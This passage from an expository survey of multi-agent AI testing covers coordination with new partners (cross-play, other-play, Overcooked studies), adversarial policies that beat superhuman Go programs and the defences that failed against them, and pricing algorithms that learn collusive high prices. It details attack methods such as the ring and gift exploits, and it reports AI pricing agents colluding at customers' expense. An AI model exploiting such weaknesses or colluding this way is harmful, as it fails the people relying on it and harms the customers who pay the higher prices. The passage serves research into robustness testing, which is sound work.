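| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The loss grew with the size of the map, as players saw less of it at once. The last two games show almost no loss, presumably because they require little coordination, so a low loss doesn't prove that an agent would cope with unfamiliar partners in a harder task. The matrix also reflects only what the reward measures, so it won't account for collisions if the reward leaves them out.

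Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss to 5.5 percent on the smallest map and 15.0 percent on the largest by training each policy against a mixture of other policies instead of a single partner. This training also slightly lowered the return with the original partner, from 30.44 to 28.20 on the smallest map.

Later work usually calls the off-diagonal test cross-play, and researchers have rematched pricing algorithms in a similar way.

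### Other-play: training against relabelled partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

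Self-play learns to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1. Nothing distinguishes these levers, so each training run settles on one arbitrarily, and agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both agents choose the one lever that pays 0.9, they get 0.9 every time.

Other-play leads agents to the odd lever by relabelling the game during training. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, which here means every way of shuffling the nine equal levers. Self-play maximises the expected return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ of two policies that train together. Other-play instead maximises

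$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. A policy that pulls one particular 1-point lever now meets a partner whose choice has been shuffled, so it earns 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever stays where it is under every shuffle.

Other-play needs an option that stands out, like the odd lever. The driving game has none, because left and right are interchangeable. Other-play would pair a left-keeping car with a left-keeper half the time and a right-keeper the other half, so every possible policy would crash in half its encounters. A local law requiring cars to keep left removes this symmetry, but the law has to come from outside training.

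Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or number. Shuffling the colours leaves the game unchanged. The team trained 12 agents with each method, using different seeds and network designs. Some methods added an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable.

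| Training method | With itself | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have nearly the same self-play scores but very different cross-play scores. The cross-play results also show that other-play was not the only thing that helped. One self-play agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

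Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the other-play bot and 85 percent with the self-play bot. With the same decks, the other-play bot did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in 2 and did worse in 3. Hu and colleagues call this small study preliminary, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

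The designers have to know a game's symmetries beforehand, and finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by learning transformations that approximately preserve the expected score and are not limited to relabelling. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) do without symmetries in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They train a series of policies at increasing levels, each responding to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this and got poor cross-play scores, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive scores.

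### A varied population of partners

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the human model might have helped only because it led the agent into more varied situations, in which case human data would be unnecessary. They thought this unlikely, partly because their group-trained agents had not done well. But those groups contained only three agents, all learning together.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested variety more thoroughly with a method they call fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them, so the new agent had to do all the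 adapting.

Including early versions of the training partners, rather than only fully trained ones, raised the agent's average deliveries per game from 4.7 to 10.6 with a human proxy and from 1.0 to 8.6 with partners that acted at random. Increasing the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but a further increase to 128 made little difference.

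Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison), including one trained with a human model and one from a group of 32 agents that had learned together. Agents that share rewards and train together tend to become alike, so a large group of them is not necessarily varied.

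This weakens Carroll and colleagues' case that agents need human data, at least in these kitchens. It does not show that human data is useless, because Strouse and colleagues built their human model from only half of five recorded games per layout.

### Studies with people in 2025 and 2026

Most Overcooked agents are tested in the same kitchen they trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. Their agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. In their study, 73 people each played 200-step games with six kinds of agent, in random order, in two kitchens called Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score in both, and the differences from all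 five other agents were significant. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained in both. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 people, the most recruits of any study in this group. Each person played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent each round. The experimenters slowed the agents to human speed. Otherwise, a fast agent could have raised the score by doing most of the work itself. The new agent, which adapts to its partner's apparent strategy, scored significantly higher than both rivals (p < 0.05), but people trusted it significantly more than only one of them. The researchers excluded inactive participants and those who failed attention checks, and the published statistics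 suggest that about 86 people remained in the score comparison.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) comes closer to a safety test. Its 40 participants played with agents from five training runs per method, so the result depends less on one lucky run. Besides scores, the experimenters counted collisions between agent and person per delivery. A team that delivers many soups by pushing past each other would get a high score but also a high collision rate.

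All of these studies pair one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also includes teams of two people and an agent, in a study with 30 participants.

### When a simulated person is enough

Simulated partners are useful for rejecting agents without human trials. Hu and colleagues regard good cross-play as necessary for good play with people, because an agent that cannot work with another run of its own training method is unlikely to work with a stranger. But it is not sufficient. The self-play bot scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, which would have led a tester to expect a competent partner. With board game players it averaged 9.15, and they lost all their lives in 17 of 20 games.

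There is less evidence that tests with human proxies and tests with people rank agents differently. Carroll, Strouse, Zhang and their colleagues each found the same winner in both kinds of test. The order below first place is less stable. In two of Carroll and colleagues' layouts, the human-aware agent's clear lead in simulation shrank to a rough tie when the agents played with people. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people made about as many deliveries with the agent trained on a human model as with the one from the large group, but they significantly preferred the first. Even tests with people can therefore rank agents differently depending on what is measured.

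The agreement about which agents did best may also be partly a selection effect. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners to choose which agents to test with people, so an agent that did badly with the simulated partners but would have done well with people had little chance of being discovered. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people, and it plans such a test with 100 participants.

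One known defect of human models is that they cover too little of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games with games played by behavior-cloned models in three kitchens. It measured each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions placed in pots, and found that people divided the work in ways the models never did.

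An agent can even do well with one model of a population and badly with another. Carroll and colleagues trained two human models, each on a different half of the same recordings, and built a planning agent that did well when it knew exactly which model it was playing with. When it planned for one model but played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible, which made such loops more likely.

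Checking a proxy against other models is therefore weak validation. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) pairs its Hanabi proxies with policies cloned from human games and reports good median scores, but in three-player games the mean is much lower than the median. Some games must have gone very badly, and a safety test should examine those first. A more direct check is to record people playing with the agent under test and see how well the proxy predicts their actions. Carroll and colleagues did this and found that their cloned models predicted fairly well. The check has to use games with that agent, because people change their behaviour to suit their partner. The same applies to the simulated road users that developers use to test driving agents.

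Any simulated partner can show that a failure is possible, as long as a real person might plausibly act the same way. Estimating how often an agent fails with people requires either a representative sample of people or a model that has already predicted such failure rates correctly.

A fair sample includes people who play badly or refuse to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues left out recorded games in which two people scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, so their human models learned from the better pairs. In the study with people, they also removed 41 games, many because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the human-aware agent's lead over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them was reasonable for a study of cooperation, but a safety test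 would need to keep such games because a robot in a public place will meet people who behave the same way.

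## A weak opponent that beats superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97 percent of games, even though it loses to amateurs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the best programs have long been far stronger than any human. Strangers should be less of a threat in a two-player zero-sum game like this, where a player can only gain from an opponent's mistakes, than in a cooking task where partners share every reward and suffer from each other's mistakes.

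This finding shows that an agent's average-case performance, meaning its expected result against some pool of opponents, can differ from its worst-case performance, meaning its result against the most damaging possible opponent.

### Why researchers expected strong play to be safe play

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, and some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Training should also remove weaknesses that self-play exposes, because when one copy of the program learns a trick that beats the other, the other loses games.

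Another argument, made by Czarnecki and colleagues in 2020, is that real-world games like Go become more transitive as the players get better. Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. By this argument, a program might lose early in training to an odd strategy that weaker players can handle, but a superhuman program shouldn't.

Go also limits what an attacker can do. The opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter every pixel. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

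### Exploitability

Let $U(\pi, \pi')$ be the expected return of a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\pi'$. The value of the game, $v$, is the most that a player can guarantee:

$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} U(\pi, \pi').$$

The exploitability of a policy is how far its own worst case falls below that value:

$$e(\pi) = v - \min_{\pi'} U(\pi, \pi').$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

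In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the equilibrium policy of playing each move with probability one third guarantees an average of 0, so $v = 0$. A policy that always plays rock averages $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$ against a pool of 100 opponents of whom 80 always play scissors, 15 always rock and 5 always paper. But an opponent who always plays paper beats it every game, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. The equilibrium policy averages 0 against the same pool, so a tester who ranked policies by average score would prefer the rock player.

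Self-play can have the same problem. If each new version learns only to beat the last one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each version beats its predecessor but is still fully exploitable. An idealised procedure, in which each player responds to the average of all past play, provably converges. Training a large network on its own recent games only approximates this procedure, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

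In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly, as researchers have done for some pricing algorithms. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, too many for this method, but testers can still train an opponent and measure how much it gains.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches by playing out promising moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Visits per move measure how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. These estimates assume that ratings are transitive at high levels of play.

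The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo stayed frozen, and the adversary could make only legal moves. Wang and colleagues started the adversary from a random network, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. They then had it play KataGo repeatedly and trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

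The adversary also searched, with 600 visits per move. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but Wang and colleagues had the adversary's search predict KataGo's replies with KataGo's network. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then the latest version with more and more search.

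The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, the scattered stones kept KataGo's large areas from counting. This trick stopped working when KataGo used even a small amount of search.

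Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against this protected version, they got a quite different adversary. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

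The ring attack also works with the passing rule switched off:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Search clearly helps, but 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

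Training this adversary took 14 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo, and an earlier version that had used 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The amount of computing power matters because a better Go program, trained for longer, could also beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness in it.

### How weak the adversary is, and how far the weakness spreads

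A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries. Wang and colleagues also put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage there because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but the team doubts that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

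The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Go was supposed to have become transitive at this level, and this cycle is the best evidence that the adversary wins through a specific weakness. It also shows the limits of ratings. KataGo's website rates each network in games against a variety of others to avoid such cycles, but all of them are KataGo networks, which may share a weakness.

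Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, with no computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs evidently misjudge a type of position that a person can recognise and set up, since an exploit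 that depended on an exact sequence of moves would be very unlikely to work for different players against different programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

The passing rule fixed one known failure, but it left a worse one and created a new one. In some standoffs the player who moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs against the version that was not allowed to pass.

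Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more general defences. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun using one of them. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-made ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against that network until it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

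Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary won with another ring. A second, the gift adversary, used no ring but got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 percent against the December network to 3 percent against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the newer network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of its games.

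For their second defence, they automated this arms race. They trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. About 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play. With a little search, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the final adversary still beat the final KataGo, and so did another adversary trained separately, without the intermediate versions.

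The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and estimate that it reached the level of top human players. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against it without further training, and an adversary won 78 percent after further training.

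| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's share of program's training compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
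| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The transformer's row looks out of place because that program had little training, while the adversary's share includes all the training of the earlier adversary it started from. The result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability, but we can infer little from it about how much training an attack on a fully trained transformer would need.

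The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, for instance, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But at equal search, the original KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between average strength and robustness, since perfect play would have both, but this defence gave up some average strength for some robustness.

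Patching worked well against the known attack, but what KataGo learned did not generalize to variations of it. The rings differ in their size and in the small group inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human player. An amateur can defend by capturing the inner group first. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that ways to generate varied attacks with less computing might eventually make this approach work. A tester who reruns only the old attack after a patch learns little beyond whether the patch fixed that attack.

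### Work since then

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the problem is still unsolved as a research question. He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. He thinks its network judges whether a group of stones is safe using rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. People usually learn the exception from a few examples, but the network needs examples of many variations, and there are too many combinations of shapes to cover them all.

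*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* proposes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It reports that the network plays better than comparable KataGo models and makes progress on the ring positions. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. Even a perfect score on such a set would not rule out a new adversary finding other weaknesses, as KataGo's history shows.

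KataGo's July 2026 release was its first to support transformers, and in late August the main training run began switching to them for self-play. KataGo's announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but report no test against a newly trained adversary. The switch may not have solved the problem, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable, although they do not rule out that a much deeper one would solve it.

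### What a failed attack can show

For any particular opponent $\pi'$,

$$v - U(\pi, \pi') \le e(\pi),$$

because the best response does at least as much damage as $\pi'$ does. A trained adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. If players draw colours at random in Go, the game is symmetric and $v = 0$, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. An adversary that wins 97.3 percent of games leaves KataGo with an average of about −0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, give or take sampling error.

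After the passing rule was added, this adversary lost 1,000 games in a row, which shows that it wins less than about 0.3 percent of the time. That result puts no upper bound on how often other opponents can win, and one of them later won every game.

In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the defence was working. The ninth adversary later beat all those versions, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues infer that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

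The same asymmetry applies to claims about compute. A defender might claim that beating a program takes at least a tenth of the compute used to train it. One successful adversary trained with less would refute the claim, but proving it would require ruling out every training method that uses less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a different kind of method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent does badly instead of training an opponent. A policy that withstands one kind of search may still fail under the other.

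### Are such opponents realistic?

A common reply is that nobody plays like the adversary. It needed about a million games against a frozen copy of its victim, and its strategy loses to everybody else. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without anyone exploiting these weaknesses, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

The reply is sound when the claim is about how often the program fails against ordinary opponents. A club player who uses KataGo to review games will rarely meet a ring. The reply is also sound when the attacker has powers that no real opponent would have. In an experiment from around the same time, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at low search by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history implies that KataGo had itself just chosen a poor move, and that an attacker who can dictate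 its moves could make it resign. Tests that disturb what a team of robots observes also raise the question of whether a real attacker could do the same.

Some opponents would defeat anyone, so losing to them reveals no particular fault. Tseng and colleagues propose identifying the losses that do reveal one by asking whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment and without hindsight, would consistently have done much better. An amateur would meet that standard against the ring attack. A driver set on ramming another car may succeed no matter who is driving that car, so a tester learns little from such a crash unless a competent human could have avoided it.

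The reply fails when real opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses and a way to practise. Many deployed policies are frozen, so an attacker who finds one winning strategy can use it repeatedly. Attackers don't always need access to the target, since they can develop a strategy on an open program and try it on a closed one. The expert who beat the KataGo bot needed only the records of someone else's attack, not the network or a million games. Once those records were public, the years in which nobody had exploited KataGo could no longer be used to predict how often people would exploit it.

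## Pricing algorithms that learn to charge high prices

KataGo's weakness only makes KataGo lose games, whereas pricing algorithms might collude and earn more at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms would come to charge high prices without being told to and without communicating. The algorithms did, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that they had also learned to punish each other for price cuts. Others have since reproduced the high prices, but a 2026 audit disputes that the algorithms learned to punish price cuts.

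### A market with two sellers

Two firms sell similar products. In each period both set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Firm $i$'s share of customers $q_i$ and its profit $\pi_i$ are

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j} e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}, \qquad \pi_i = (p_i - c_i)\,q_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the price, $c_i = 1$ is the cost of one unit, $a_i = 2$ is the product's quality and $a_0 = 0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. Customers switch more readily to the cheaper product when $\mu$, set here to $0.25$, is smaller.

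In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. Two separate firms would also earn 0.337 each if both charged 1.925, but either could then earn 0.412 that period by cutting its price to 1.66, which would reduce its rival's profit to 0.200. When the game repeats, a firm might keep its price high because it expects its rival to respond to a cut with low prices later.

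### How the algorithms learn

Each firm uses Q-learning to choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price, 3,375 cells in all. The cell $Q(s,p)$ holds its current estimate of the total profit from charging $p$ in state $s$ and choosing the best prices afterwards. Profits are discounted by a factor of $\delta = 0.95$ per period.

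In each period the algorithm finds the row for the current state. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a price at random, and otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in that row. It then observes its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and adjusts the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Suppose the cell holds 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best value in the new row is 6. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.15, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15.

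The probability $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so the algorithms begin by choosing prices at random and end by almost always choosing the price that looks best. Calvano and colleagues considered training complete when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which usually took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Learning is slow because each algorithm updates only one cell per period and its rival is learning too. Nearly all of the pairs settled, although Q-learning among several agents is not guaranteed to.

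### The collusion index

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. In their main experiment of 1,000 training sessions, the average was 0.85. With three firms it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the audit that disputes the punishment, apply the same idea to prices:

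$$\text{CI} = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price, $p^N$ the equilibrium price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. Their trained pairs averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of 1.473 + 0.668 × (1.925 − 1.473), or about 1.775.

The figures 0.85 and 0.668 describe much the same outcome. Two firms that both charge 1.775 would score about 0.87 on the profit scale, because profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level. That price is 20 percent above the equilibrium price, and it raises the share of customers who buy nothing from about 6 to about 17 percent.

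### A forced price cut

Economists usually call high prices collusive only if firms sustain them by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. Calvano and colleagues therefore did not take high prices alone as proof that the algorithms were colluding. Without such rewards and punishments, the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon abandon software that made such an expensive mistake, so competition authorities would have little reason to worry about it.

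They therefore used an impulse-response test, which disturbs a settled system and records what follows. After a trained pair of algorithms had settled, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. They then let the firm follow its own policy again.

The rival responded by cutting its own price. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival's price dropped to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both firms then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the firm that had undercut earned less discounted profit than if it had kept its price unchanged, typically 3 to 4 percent less.

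Other results supported the interpretation that the algorithms were punishing price cuts. After a small forced cut, both firms cut further, which Calvano and colleagues thought hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their stable level. Learning settings that produced harsher responses to cuts also tended to produce higher profits. Prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when punishment could not work, because the algorithms either had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits.

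That last result does not hold for every kind of algorithm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which algorithms that could not punish anyone still arrived at high prices.

### What the response reacts to

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market for two million periods each, then froze the policies and used them for all their main tests. They first repeated the forced price cut and got the same pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 (92 percent). On average, the firm forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

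They then forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for one period. This gives the rival extra customers, so it has nothing to retaliate against. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and both firms then returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. The result shows that the algorithms had not learned to punish only undercutting. They may still have learned a cruder rule of starting a price war after any departure from the usual prices, which in theory can also sustain high prices.

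The return to the old prices turned out to be weak evidence. Two frozen policies without randomness always produce the same next state from a given state, and with only 225 states, every path must eventually settle on one price pair or a repeating cycle. For example, two policies might stay at (1.78, 1.78) until a forced cut takes them to (1.66, 1.78), then move to (1.54, 1.54), (1.70, 1.70) and back to (1.78, 1.78). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the paths from all 225 states and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, every state led to the same final price pair or cycle, so these policies would return to it after any disturbance.

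Calvano and colleagues had already reported a very similar result, with 92 percent of their sessions returning from every state. They took this to mean that the algorithms reliably resume cooperation, but the results of both studies fit either interpretation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on policies made from random tables to see how much of the pattern depends on learning. These policies serve as a null model, which gives the result to expect if the agents had learned nothing from training.

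| After a forced price cut | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to their earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random pairs returned in seven cases out of ten, so a return is not in itself a sign of a learned scheme. After training, pairs returned faster, more reliably and more often to high prices. The table covers only the return, so it does not account for the rival's low price before the return, which is what costs an undercutter money.

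A table of 225 states is large enough to hold a punishment rule, so its size does not explain the absence of one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules into tables of the same size. One charged the equilibrium price whenever the rival had just priced below a threshold. When a scripted rival undercut it for five periods, it punished for exactly five periods and then stopped. The other used its own last price to track whether it was already punishing, and once it started, it never stopped.

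They also looked at how each trained agent's price depended on its rival's last price. If the low prices after a disturbance were sensible replies to the rival, they should have resembled the one-period best response, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents.

Finally, each agent played scripted opponents. One, known as grim trigger, charges a high price until the other firm undercuts it, then charges the equilibrium price forever. The experimenters started the game at the high price because grim trigger would often have punished immediately from a random starting state. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut it, and they never went back to cooperating. So most agents have no general ability to recognise a partner worth cooperating with. This result is better evidence of how agents respond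 to threats than of whether they make them, and a frozen agent cannot learn from the punishment it receives.

### New partners, with and without further learning

An agent that had learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents from different training runs, much as in the joint policy correlation test. Across 2,000 random matchings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, meaning that the price dropped from about 1.775 to 1.534. In 7.4 percent of matchings, prices ended up below the one-period equilibrium.

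The collapse does not by itself disprove punishment. Two agents that each punish any departure from their own usual price would also fail together if their usual prices differed, since each would treat the other's usual price as a departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore looked separately at agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index for these agents fell just as far, to 0.138. The agents had evidently lost more than a shared price, because each had learned how to return to high prices from the states that its original partner tended to produce.

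This failure to transfer depends on what the agents observe. Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work the audit describes, found a similar collapse with 20 possible prices. But when each agent saw only its own last price, the collusion persisted after a change of partner.

Calvano and colleagues had also paired their agents with new partners, but let them keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. A tester who froze the agents would miss this recovery and report that a change of partner ends the high prices.

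Both reports are correct, and which one matters depends on what the seller deploys. The frozen test is relevant if the software only applies a policy it learned beforehand. If the software keeps learning, the length of the recovery matters. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery in such experiments at roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes and more than four and a half years if they change every hour.

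Luo and colleagues asked whether pricing algorithms could learn to charge high prices faster, and whether firms would choose software that allows this. They trained 1,000 policies in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their partners and how well they performed against an opponent playing a best response. In their experiment, each firm chooses a type of policy and how fast the policy keeps learning, then competes with a firm whose policy was trained separately. They simulated the combinations and looked for choices that neither firm would want to change.

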